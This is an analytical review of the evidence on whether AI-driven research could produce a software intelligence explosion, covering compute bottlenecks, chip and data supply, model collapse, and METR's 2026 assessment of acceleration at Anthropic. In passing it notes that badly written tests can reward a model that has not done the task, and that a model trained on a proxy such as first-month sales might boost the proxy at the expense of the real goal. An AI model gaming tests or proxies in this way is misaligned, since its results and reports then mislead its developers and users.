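Until recently the evidence about σ came from other industries. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson discusses an argument by researchers at Epoch AI, who borrowed an estimate of about 0.7 for labour and capital in US manufacturing. They concluded that a software explosion would end before efficiency had risen tenfold. Davidson was not sure how they got the tenfold figure, but the formula gives something close to it. With a ceiling of 5.7 and a return to research of one, the growing difficulty of research cancels the whole gain in effort by the time efficiency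 has risen 5.7-fold.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ in AI research itself, using prices. If compute gets cheaper relative to researchers, a company that can easily replace researchers with compute will shift heavily towards compute, while a company that needs the two in fixed proportions will keep roughly the same mix.

They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year: DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. Headcounts came from PitchBook, a business database, training compute from Epoch AI, and the cost of compute from chip rental prices. Wages came from financial statements where these existed, and otherwise from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. They assumed that AI did none of the research in this period.

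Whitfill and Wu fitted two versions of the formula to these data and got opposite answers.

| What researchers combine with | Estimated elasticity | Standard error | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw compute | 2.58 | 0.34 | Labour replaces compute easily |
| Experiments near the size of the largest models | −0.10 | 0.18 | Extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments |

A negative elasticity is impossible in this model, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When Whitfill and Wu allow for their uncertainty about the data, the standard errors roughly double, but the two results still disagree.

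The answers differ because the price of compute fell while the price of a large experiment rose. Over the decade, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it. Companies do this when the cheaper input is a good substitute for the more expensive one. But the largest models grew so quickly that an experiment at a tenth of their size, for example, became more expensive relative to wages. Companies that spend a growing share of their budgets on something that is getting more expensive probably can't do without it.

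Whitfill and Wu had no series for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. The number of large experiments a company can run is its research compute divided by its training compute, so this coarse assumption makes the number constant. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, so the close fit is unsurprising and the result depends mainly on how headcounts (which include sales and operations staff) moved with prices. A ratio of one to three is also hard to reconcile with the earlier estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, although the two may define training differently.

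The raw-compute estimate, an elasticity of 2.58, also implies that with equal weights, a laboratory that lost every chip it uses for experiments would still do research at about a third of its former speed, which few people who train models would believe. Whitfill and Wu add the statistical objection that if raw compute were the right input, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the estimate.

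Most of their checks, such as using only DeepMind's data or leaving out 2024, left the two estimates far apart. But calculating compute prices differently lowered the raw-compute estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe these estimates as qualitatively similar, yet 0.89 is below the threshold of one, so research effort would have a ceiling. But that ceiling would be more than 300 times today's effort, so it would hardly affect the early stages of an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, which seems right. The study did show that what matters most is whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models.

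### Whether small experiments would be enough

Davidson expects σ to be between 0.83 and 1, higher than most estimates from other industries. One of his main reasons is that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. If efficiency doubles, a laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. In the formula, K and L then double together, so research effort doubles too, whatever the value of σ, and no longer has a ceiling.

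The loop gain depends heavily on whether efficiency multiplies only the researchers or the experiments as well. Suppose σ is one, the weights are equal, and the return to research is 1.5, as in one of the earlier estimates for AI software. If efficiency multiplies only the researchers, the gain is 0.75 and the acceleration fades. If it multiplies both, the gain is 1.5 and the acceleration sustains itself.

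Sceptics answer that the important experiments are close in size to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms reduce the computation needed for both by the same factor, so a laboratory that uses the freed computation to train a more capable model can run no more large experiments than before. It could instead hold its models at a fixed capability for a while and run more copies and more tests, but that would produce only what Ord calls a labour explosion.

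Davidson replies that researchers can run smaller experiments and extrapolate. Whitfill and Wu allow for this in their model. If results from runs a thousandth of full size carry over, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many useful experiments, but this is a one-time gain. To keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips, AI researchers would have to extrapolate from smaller and smaller runs, which would at some point be too small to be informative. GovAI regards the question as open. It notes that people can already extrapolate some results from very small models, and thinks more research could plausibly improve these methods.

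Davidson also appeals to history. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer experiments at close to full size. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't. This is good evidence against an elasticity of zero. It is weaker evidence against moderate values, because companies were also hiring quickly, and more researchers could have made up for fewer experiments. The leading companies may also have kept running as many large experiments as before, since a company can do this if its research compute grows as fast as its training runs.

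Davidson's other main argument is that low elasticities imply speed limits that are hard to believe. He finds it implausible that even trillions of superintelligent researchers couldn't make algorithms improve ten times as fast as today. They could think of better ideas, design better experiments, stop unpromising runs early and optimise every part of the software. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median guess was six times. With an elasticity of 0.7, even infinitely many researchers couldn't achieve that. Eight guesses are weak evidence, though, and a sceptic can accept a low speed limit, a response Davidson thinks is worth exploring.

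GovAI suggests imagining the reverse, and says progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers or if they worked ten times more slowly. That is likely true, but it doesn't show that ten times as many would speed progress up, because we would also expect a dramatic slowdown if researchers and chips were poor substitutes. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and equal weights on labour and chips, a tenth of the labour cuts research effort to 18% of its former level, while ten times the labour raises it by only 82%.

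Davidson gives further reasons to doubt the estimates from manufacturing. They come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several powers of ten. This is a good reason to distrust the ceilings, but the formula could be wrong in either direction. The estimates also cover only changes in the number of workers, whereas AI researchers would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous.

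Economists tend to find higher elasticities over longer periods, perhaps because firms invent methods that suit the inputs they have. Automated researchers might do this in weeks. Some routes to better AI, such as better tools for existing models, need few large experiments, and a laboratory would turn to whichever route its chips restricted least. Davidson gives the extreme case that automated researchers could in principle work through a neural network's calculations in their heads. He doesn't think this is practical, and it wouldn't save any chips because the researchers themselves would run on them.

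Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, an essay critical of forecasts of rapid takeoff, argues that computing is so scarce at the leading laboratories that they are unlikely to let AI researchers use billions of dollars' worth of it. Most of it goes to fairly low-risk improvements for the next model. The essay proposes that if AI research were about to accelerate itself, companies would put research ahead of serving customers, so a falling share of compute for research would be evidence against an explosion. However, this objection depends on companies' priorities, which change when AI research becomes more productive. OpenAI increased the share of its research compute that runs coding models a hundredfold, which suggests that a company can reallocate chips quickly when it sees a reason to, though writing code needs much less compute than testing new kinds of model.

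Davidson estimates a 10–40% chance that effective training compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) rises at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. That is more than twelve years of progress at the ordinary rate of 2.5-fold a year, so it requires much more progress than an intelligence explosion as defined here. He expects a shortage of chips to matter little until AI has multiplied research labour by more than a thousand, and perhaps a great deal after that. His range for σ supports this only in part, because a thousand times the labour would raise research effort to 10 times today's level at one end of the range and 32 times at the other.

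### Gains that appear only in large training runs

Even a laboratory that could run every experiment it wanted might find that better algorithms were of little use without larger training runs. By one widely used estimate, the algorithms behind language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates where this gain came from.

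The researchers began with a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most components changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the improvements together, including the move from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Even with published estimates for improvements the researchers could not test well, such as better data, the total gain for small models was less than a factor of 100.

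The missing gains seem to come from scale. In the experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. At the compute levels of 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, the gap was about 77-fold. If the trend held up to the scale of 2023 training runs, even an early transformer would be 352 times as efficient as the LSTM.

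A second change also mattered more in large runs. In 2020 an influential rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training text favoured the bigger model. In 2022 researchers replaced it with Chinchilla scaling, which increases both equally. By 2023 the switch had contributed another factor of 3.7. The other changes Gundlach and colleagues counted contributed a factor of only 2.6, bringing the total to about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the two changes whose effects depend on size account for 88% of that total.

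So the transformer's measured advantage over the LSTM kept growing for years after the transformer was invented, only because companies trained larger models. Standard estimates count that growth as new algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate the problem with a series of ever-larger modern transformers, whose efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM's but is always twice that of an ordinary transformer.

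If most progress is of this kind, fixed training compute would put a cap on it. Cunningham and colleagues show why with a deliberately extreme formula. The usual assumption is that capability equals algorithmic efficiency times training compute, A × T. They replace it with

C = min(A, T) × T

In this case, better algorithms raise capability only until A reaches T. If training compute (T) is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing, although the usual formula would give 100,000. An automated laboratory could keep finding more efficient algorithms but would gain no capability from them until it had more chips for training. In the loop gain, the response of capability to efficiency (c) would drop to zero.

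If growing training runs produced part of the measured gain in efficiency, research effort contributed less, and the historical return to research would also be too optimistic a guide to a period of fixed compute. GovAI accepts this and says it would bias existing estimates upwards. The point also weakens Davidson's argument from history, because larger training runs could have sustained measured progress even while large experiments became a bottleneck.

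Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they had the compute for them. If compute had been fixed, researchers would have had little reason to look for algorithms that need enormous runs, and no way to test them. A laboratory that told its AI researchers to improve models without more chips might get algorithms that use its existing chips more and more efficiently, as university groups with small budgets already try to do.

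The reply is plausible, but the record of small models is not very encouraging. University groups have had limited computing throughout this period and good reason to make the most of it, yet algorithms for small models became less than 100 times more efficient over eleven years, or at most about 1.5 times a year. Gundlach and colleagues point out that these algorithms may have improved less than hardware did. This doesn't rule out faster progress by millions of AI researchers working with a fixed but very large amount of compute, which has no precedent.

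Their results also affect the debate about small experiments, because an improvement that depends on scale can look unimpressive in a small test, and some improvements might even make small models worse. The 2020 rule, for example, was wrong partly because it came from models that were too small. But Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's growing advantage with models of no more than 29 million adjustable numbers, which are tiny by current standards, by testing several sizes and comparing the slopes. However, they knew what they were looking for, as someone testing thousands of new ideas would not.

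The exact figures depend on a long extrapolation. Small errors in the LSTM's slope would change the figure of 352 considerably, but the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the explained gain when Gundlach and colleagues vary the difference in slopes by 25% either way. The study ends in 2023, so it omits most of the reinforcement learning that has since become important. It is convincing evidence that past gains depended on scale, but it is harder to tell whether future gains must. Fixed training compute would most likely cap gains, and the cap would rise when companies could afford larger runs.

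### How quickly the supply of chips can grow

Neither kind of shortage would be permanent, because the number of chips isn't fixed. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, or doubled every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is slower than in 2023, when it grew roughly sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before the next generation of chips.

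The constant-elasticity formula has constant returns, so doubling both inputs doubles the output, and the ceiling on research effort rises in proportion to experimental compute. With an elasticity of 0.5 and chips growing 2.5-fold a year, a ceiling of 2 becomes 5 after one year and 12.5 after two. Once AI labour is abundant, research effort grows as fast as the supply of chips. If the return to research is one, algorithmic efficiency then also grows 2.5-fold a year, which is about its historical rate. Automation would therefore cause a jump in research effort, followed by growth at the same rate as the chip supply. If progress depends on the number of experiments near full size, even this growth disappears whenever companies use the extra chips to enlarge their largest training runs in the same proportion.

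Computing capacity for running AI researchers is growing faster than capacity for experiments. Running agents depends heavily on memory and on communication between chips, as well as on raw arithmetic. Using a measure that accounts for all three, Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The ratio of potential AI labour to raw compute therefore rose by almost 80%, before counting any improvement in the models. If labour is a poor substitute for experiments, much of this extra labour will go unused.

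Large training runs also need many chips working together. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025, and that the largest had more than 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars and used as much power as a medium-sized city.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) uses a dataset that covers only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, but newer figures show similar growth. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

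Power has grown more slowly than computing. The record for power at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The two trends imply that the largest sites get roughly 40% more computing from each unit of power every year. If that continued, a company that could get no more electricity could still expand its computing by about 40% a year by replacing its chips, though that is far below the current growth rate.

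Training runs can't outgrow the supply of chips forever either. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If a training run used 1% of the world's AI computing today, and both training compute and the world's supply kept growing at their current rates, a run would need all of it in a little over eight years. Training runs would have to grow more slowly well before then, which would also slow any algorithmic gains that depend on their size.

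AI could speed up the supply of hardware, and it already helps to design chips. But according to GovAI, a company can use software improvements almost immediately, while hardware improvements typically have to wait for years of manufacturing and construction. Suppose that designing a new chip takes one year, and that mass-producing it and building data centres for it take two. Instant design would shorten each round from three years to two. The hardware loop would not accelerate much until AI and robots also sped up manufacturing and construction. A shortage of chips could therefore delay an explosion by years without preventing it.

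The delay would vary by country. Epoch AI estimates that, since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A Chinese laboratory would probably run short of computing capacity for experiments sooner than an American one with equally good AI researchers.

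Because so much of the capacity is in the United States, American politics affects the whole world's supply. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, and that developers have cancelled $85 billion worth of projects in three years. Chip sales have kept growing, but sales figures would not yet show the loss of data centres due to open in later years. Such cancellations would matter most to the software loop if Gundlach and colleagues are right that better algorithms need ever larger training runs.

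## Whether scarce data would stop the loop

More chips let a company train larger models, but those models also need data to learn from. In the feedback loop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, data enter at the step where algorithmic efficiency and training compute produce capability. If data were scarce, human or AI researchers could keep finding better algorithms, but each one would raise capability by less.

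Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from a formula for a model's loss that makes this easier to see:

loss = u + v/N^p + w/D^q

N is how many adjustable numbers the model has, and D is how much text it is trained on. The other letters are constants, and u is the loss that remains however large N and D become. If the two fractions start out equal, making the model infinitely large without adding text removes only half of the loss that scaling both could remove.

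How serious a shortage would be depends on the kind of data. AI can sort or rephrase the existing stock of human text but can't add to it. Practice tasks for reinforcement learning are easier to supply when a computer can check the answers, because AI can then write new tasks and grade its own attempts. Records of real-world outcomes, such as whether a drug worked or a business survived, build up only as fast as the events happen.

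### How much human text is left

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) predicted that AI developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. In their 2024 revision, which Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* summarises, they estimate the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion, and expect developers to be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. The date moved because two discoveries raised the estimate of usable text. Carefully filtered web pages can train models better than collections of books and scientific papers, which raised the estimate about fivefold. Models can also train on the same text several times with little harm, which raised it another two- to fivefold.

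The date also depends on how companies train their models. Smaller models cost less to run, so companies often "overtrain" them on more text than would be best if only the cost of training mattered. Epoch AI calculated that the stock would last until 2027 if companies overtrained by a factor of 5, but only until 2025 if they overtrained by a factor of 100. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, puts the factor for leading models as high as 100. If both figures are right, the leading companies used up the stock around 2025, and their models kept improving.

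Progress would continue for a time after new text ran out. A company can train larger models on the same text, and Epoch AI estimates that this would keep bringing gains until training compute had grown up to 100-fold. At the recent growth rate of four- to fivefold a year, that would take about three years.

The stock of text runs out because training runs grow. If software alone drives the acceleration, the number of chips stays fixed, so a run could process more text only if better algorithms reduced the compute needed per token. A shortage of text therefore threatens the fast, software-only loop less than the slower one, in which revenue buys more chips. The fast loop does need steady efficiency gains, though, and past gains may have come from better data.

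### Whether algorithmic progress was really data progress

Ho and colleagues fitted their formula to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They allowed for two kinds of algorithmic progress, which were reaching the same performance with a smaller model and reaching it with less text. Nearly all the progress was of the second kind. Between a 2012 network and GPT-3, for example, more efficient use of text accounted for 16.8% of the total improvement and more efficient use of model size for 2.1%. The rest came from bigger models and more text. Cunningham and colleagues mention the reassuring interpretation that algorithms mostly reduce the amount of data needed, so better algorithms would ease a shortage.

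In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025) argues that most of the improvement credited to algorithms comes from better data. Qwen3, a Chinese model from 2025, has practically the same architecture and training set-up as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. Llama 2 learned mostly from loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 learned from vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and quiz questions resembling the tests used to judge models. AI companies also pay doctors and other experts to write questions with worked answers, and they build replicas of websites such as Amazon for agents to practise on. Millidge compares the resulting models to a child whose parents have prepared them for one exam since birth.

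The two positions are closer than they look. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish better text from better use of text, because both let a developer reach the same loss with less text. Ho later called the result weak evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, because small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes moved most of the gains from data to model size. Ho now thinks better data may explain most of the progress.

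Millidge proposes training old and new architectures on old and new data with the same compute, but offers no measurements. Dwarkesh reports a similar experiment, using seven model recipes and seven public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed to reach a given score on ten fairly easy benchmarks by a factor of 12.0, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. If these gains were independent, together they would cut compute by a factor of 44. But changing both cut it by only a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years, so the gains seem to overlap a good deal.

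The training runs were also tiny by commercial standards, and small models probably benefit most from careful data selection because they have little capacity to spare. Dwarkesh adds that much research on models was meant instead to make very large training runs possible. This fits Gundlach and colleagues' finding that a few inventions became more valuable as companies scaled up. Their measure, loss on ordinary text, would miss much of the benefit of data aimed at particular tasks, so both explanations could be partly right.

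If Millidge is right, the estimated return to research would change little. He guesses that spending on data grows three- to fourfold a year, about as fast as the other inputs. The work that AI would have to take over would change more. Some of that work suits automation, because an AI researcher can train small models on different selections of text and keep the best selection. But most of the collections in Dwarkesh's experiment came from the same crawl of the web, and selecting from a fixed stock can bring only limited gains. Collecting expert knowledge that nobody has written down is harder to automate. Millidge took the need for so much of this knowledge as a reason to expect human-level AI slightly later.

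Some gains from data also don't improve the most capable models. In distillation, a small model learns from the output of a larger one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. This counts as a large gain in efficiency, but copying a teacher doesn't by itself produce a model better than the teacher.

### When a model's own output degrades its successor

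The developer of the most capable model can't get training data from a better one, so it might train the next model on its own model's output. Suppose the model writes 1,000 sentences and its successor learns from those alone. An expression the model uses on average once in every 1,000 sentences has a 37% chance of not appearing in the sample. If it doesn't appear, neither the successor nor any later model learns it. In this process, which researchers call model collapse, rare expressions and facts disappear first, and after enough rounds little variety remains.

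Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, turned this into an argument against an intelligence explosion. Let α be the share of fresh real-world data in each round of training. The average of some quantity that the model has learned, such as the typical length of a sentence, then changes as follows:

new average = (1 − α) × old average + α × true average + random error

If α is zero, the errors accumulate, and after 100 rounds their variance is 100 times that of a single round. If α is 0.1, the real data keep pulling the average back, and the variance levels off at about 5.3 times that of a single round. In the January 2026 version of the paper, Zenil argued that a self-improving AI must eventually rely on its own output, so α would have to fall towards zero and collapse would be inevitable.

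The share of real data can fall toward zero without causing collapse. Suppose a developer keeps the original text and adds an equal-sized batch of model output every round. Real text makes up less and less of the total, but each new batch has less effect than the one before. In this simple setup, the variance never exceeds 1.64 times that of the first round, so the models hardly degrade, though they don't improve.

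A model needs some source of correction to improve, and an automatic checker can provide one. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. If it makes 20 independent attempts at each problem, it gets at least one right answer on 88% of the problems. A checker that discards the wrong answers leaves solutions much better than the model's typical work, and training on these can improve the model.

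The checker is most needed on problems at the limit of the model's ability, and there it has to be very reliable. Suppose it accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, 95% of the accepted answers are correct. If the model is right 1% of the time, only 17% are correct, and the next model is trained mostly on wrong answers.

A later version of Zenil's paper drops the claim that collapse is inevitable and adds a small experiment. Programs had to infer a hidden rule from eight digits, each a zero or a one, with one more digit added in each of 14 rounds. A program that made up the extra digits ended up predicting 54% of later digits correctly, barely better than guessing. A program that received true digits from random positions reached 99%. One that asked for the digits it was least sure of reached 100% and found the rule in about five rounds, rather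 than the seven needed with random positions. The benefit of true digits is unsurprising, but the last result suggests that a capable AI could learn more from each real measurement by choosing what to measure.

Zenil now makes the narrower claim that generating text and retraining on it are not enough for an intelligence explosion. He says a counterexample would be a system that kept making discoveries across changing subjects, which outsiders could verify, while learning only by matching patterns in data. The system could have no independent evaluation and no equivalent of building testable models of how things work.

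This is a clear test, but the claim leaves most routes to an explosion open. An AI system doing research already uses independent evaluation when it times its code or tests a new training method on unseen text. Zenil still worries that AI systems will increasingly write their own tests. He measured 26 language models and found some evidence that models from the same family share unusual errors, though he chose that comparison after an earlier one had shown no family resemblance. If they do, a company that has its models grade one another may miss the errors they share.

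### Checkable tasks and slow outcomes

AI can produce some checkable tasks in almost unlimited quantities. A program can make a factoring problem by multiplying two large primes and giving only the product. It can make a debugging exercise by breaking a working program and keeping the tests. Making either task is much easier than solving it. Formal mathematics has the further advantage that a proof checker can recognise a correct proof even if nobody knew beforehand whether the statement was true.

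Attempting such tasks still uses computing power, and a badly written test can reward a model that has not done the task. Epoch AI raises the possibility that better practice environments alone could drive a software intelligence explosion, but leaves the question open.

AI has no similar way to produce long-term outcomes. Suppose a company wants to learn which advice helps new businesses survive for five years. A million copies of a model could advise a million businesses at once, but the company would still have to wait five years for the results. In a decade it could complete only two rounds if the second built on the first, and by then the economy might have changed enough to make the lessons less useful.

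Simulations can replace waiting for real outcomes when people know the rules well enough to write them down, as they do for games and parts of engineering but not for most social questions. A developer could instead reward early signs of success, such as first-month sales, but the resulting model might be good at raising those sales and bad at keeping businesses alive.

AI can still increase the supply of real-world data. Economic growth generates more of it, as in the data loop described earlier, and better models can design more informative experiments. These experiments would help a lot with questions that can be answered quickly, but much less with those that take years.

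### Faster progress in mathematics than elsewhere

The most likely result is that the narrow capabilities needed to improve algorithms accelerate while broad ones lag. For the broad capabilities to accelerate too, Cunningham and colleagues derive the condition

total elasticity + s > 1

Here s measures how the effect of algorithmic efficiency on broad capabilities changes as efficiency rises. The value of s is negative if, for instance, a shortage of real-world data makes each further gain in efficiency less useful outside the laboratory.

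The earlier example had a total elasticity of 1.3. If s is −0.5, the two add up to 0.8, so algorithmic progress accelerates but progress in broad capabilities doesn't. After about three years, algorithmic efficiency has risen a thousandfold and is growing eight times as fast as at the start. Broad capabilities are still improving, but at a quarter of their original rate.

Companies can also choose which abilities to advance. willdepue's *A Stargate for Data* attributes OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's lead in cybersecurity to concentrated work on training text, tasks and practice environments for those subjects.

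Some clear examples come from mathematics. In 2024 AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, practised by trying to prove or disprove millions of statements in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. It and a second system, for geometry, then solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six, writing their proofs in ordinary language. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, a system that writes programs and builds on those that score best, had found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a well-known 1969 method needs.

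The matrix result counts against the view that models trained on human text can only recombine what people already know, because nobody had published that method for AlphaEvolve to copy. In January, Zenil had relied on a theorem that processing data can't add information about where the data came from. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't rule out discoveries in mathematics, because a proof only shows what already follows from the axioms. Finding a proof takes a lot of searching, which needs computing power more than new data.

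These successes are weaker evidence that AI can speed up its own development. Solving Olympiad problems doesn't make a model better at AI research. The matrix result seems more relevant, since training a neural network consists largely of multiplying matrices. But even when applied repeatedly to matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, the new method would need only about 13% fewer multiplications than the 1969 method, and extra additions and data movement could cancel the gain. AlphaEvolve contributed more directly, creating a real but weak feedback loop, by rewriting a low-level program used to train Google's Gemini models. Google DeepMind reported that this program became 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

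People had also stated the problems precisely before AI solved them. They translated the Olympiad problems into Lean for AlphaProof, and AlphaEvolve's users supply a program that scores its attempts.

Only part of AI research is this easy to specify and check. A researcher can find out in minutes whether a program runs faster, but testing a new architecture at full scale requires an expensive training run, and it may take years to learn whether a line of research was worth pursuing. The mathematical results are therefore a good reason to expect rapid progress in work such as optimising code, but a much weaker reason to expect it in choosing what to research.

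## What measurements up to December 2026 show

In November and December 2026, outsiders got their first detailed evidence of how fast two leading companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, are improving their models. METR published the results of eleven weeks of research inside Anthropic, and both companies released pretraining loss figures of a kind rarely made public.

AI progress has very probably become faster, at least on tasks with clear answers. AI itself is probably a large part of the reason, though a one-time change in training methods would explain much of the same data. Nobody has shown that the speed-up is now self-sustaining, and rough estimates from these measurements suggest that it is not yet.

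### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October, METR staff investigated whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before. They studied the company's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Their answer, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), relies partly on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, so models the company never released could count too.

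AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic has therefore made as much progress in one year as it would have made in about two at the old pace, which is a large change but well short of compressing years of progress into months.

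*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The choice of method affects the estimate more. When METR changed its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

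A jump can also look like a change of slope. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, redrew METR's graph and found that it also fits a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. METR thought a jump with no change of slope was less plausible, because newer unreleased models continued the faster trend. An unusually slow period before October 2025 could also have made the later rise look steeper than it was.

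Most of the METR team estimated that the pace was about twice the old one, and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They relied partly on evidence that the public cannot see. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of what METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Those estimates are close to what is needed to calculate the loop gain. Outsiders can therefore check that Anthropic's scores rose faster, but can check much less of the explanation.

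METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If so, the other sources of progress, such as algorithms and data, must have sped up by more than the headline figure. For example, if growth in training compute supplied half of the old rate of progress and has not changed, the contribution from other sources has risen from 0.5 to 1.4 times the old overall rate, a 2.8-fold increase.

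### A single speed-up at each company

One possible explanation doesn't involve AI doing any of the research. In 2024 AI companies began using reinforcement learning on a large scale to train models that reason at length before they answer. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, points out that the highest ECI scores started rising about twice as fast in mid or late 2024. Nearly all of that acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models sped up only in late 2025, also by a factor of about two, and the change is visible in the public ECI without internal data.

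Each company's progress has sped up only once. If coding agents had caused a second acceleration on top of the one from reinforcement learning, the best models might now be improving four times as fast as they did originally. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, because the agents were not good enough at the time. nostalgebraist therefore asks why reinforcement learning wouldn't also explain Anthropic's acceleration a year later.

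Combined figures can be misleading, so it matters that nostalgebraist looks at one company at a time. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an example. The combined revenue of the leading companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total accelerated mainly because Anthropic made up a growing share of it.

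Epoch AI also found that, when reasoning models arrived, progress accelerated on three of the four capability measures it examined. The exception was an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and allows no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies had not been using reinforcement learning to train models for such conditions.

The essay *METR Time Horizons* estimates that the length of tasks models can complete has been growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. On a logarithmic scale, the pace has doubled. The essay predicts that progress will slow in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning accounts for a sizable share of compute spending. While that share is small, a company can multiply its spending on reinforcement learning many times over without increasing its total budget. Once the share is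 large, that spending can grow only about as fast as the budget.

METR accepts part of this account. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but guesses that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. METR fits a single steeper line to the whole period, so if both claims are right, AI's contribution must have grown at about the same time as the other factors faded. The essay's forecast makes this coincidence fairly plausible, but nostalgebraist's explanation doesn't require it.

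The interviews provide some direct evidence. One Anthropic researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up. The staff had no consensus on AI's share of it, and METR calls its 80% figure substantially uncertain. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life".

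If the pace of improvement in Anthropic's models rose from 1 to 1.9, and the guess that AI supplied 80% of the increase is right, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2. AI would then be making the models improve only about 1.6 times as fast as they otherwise would.

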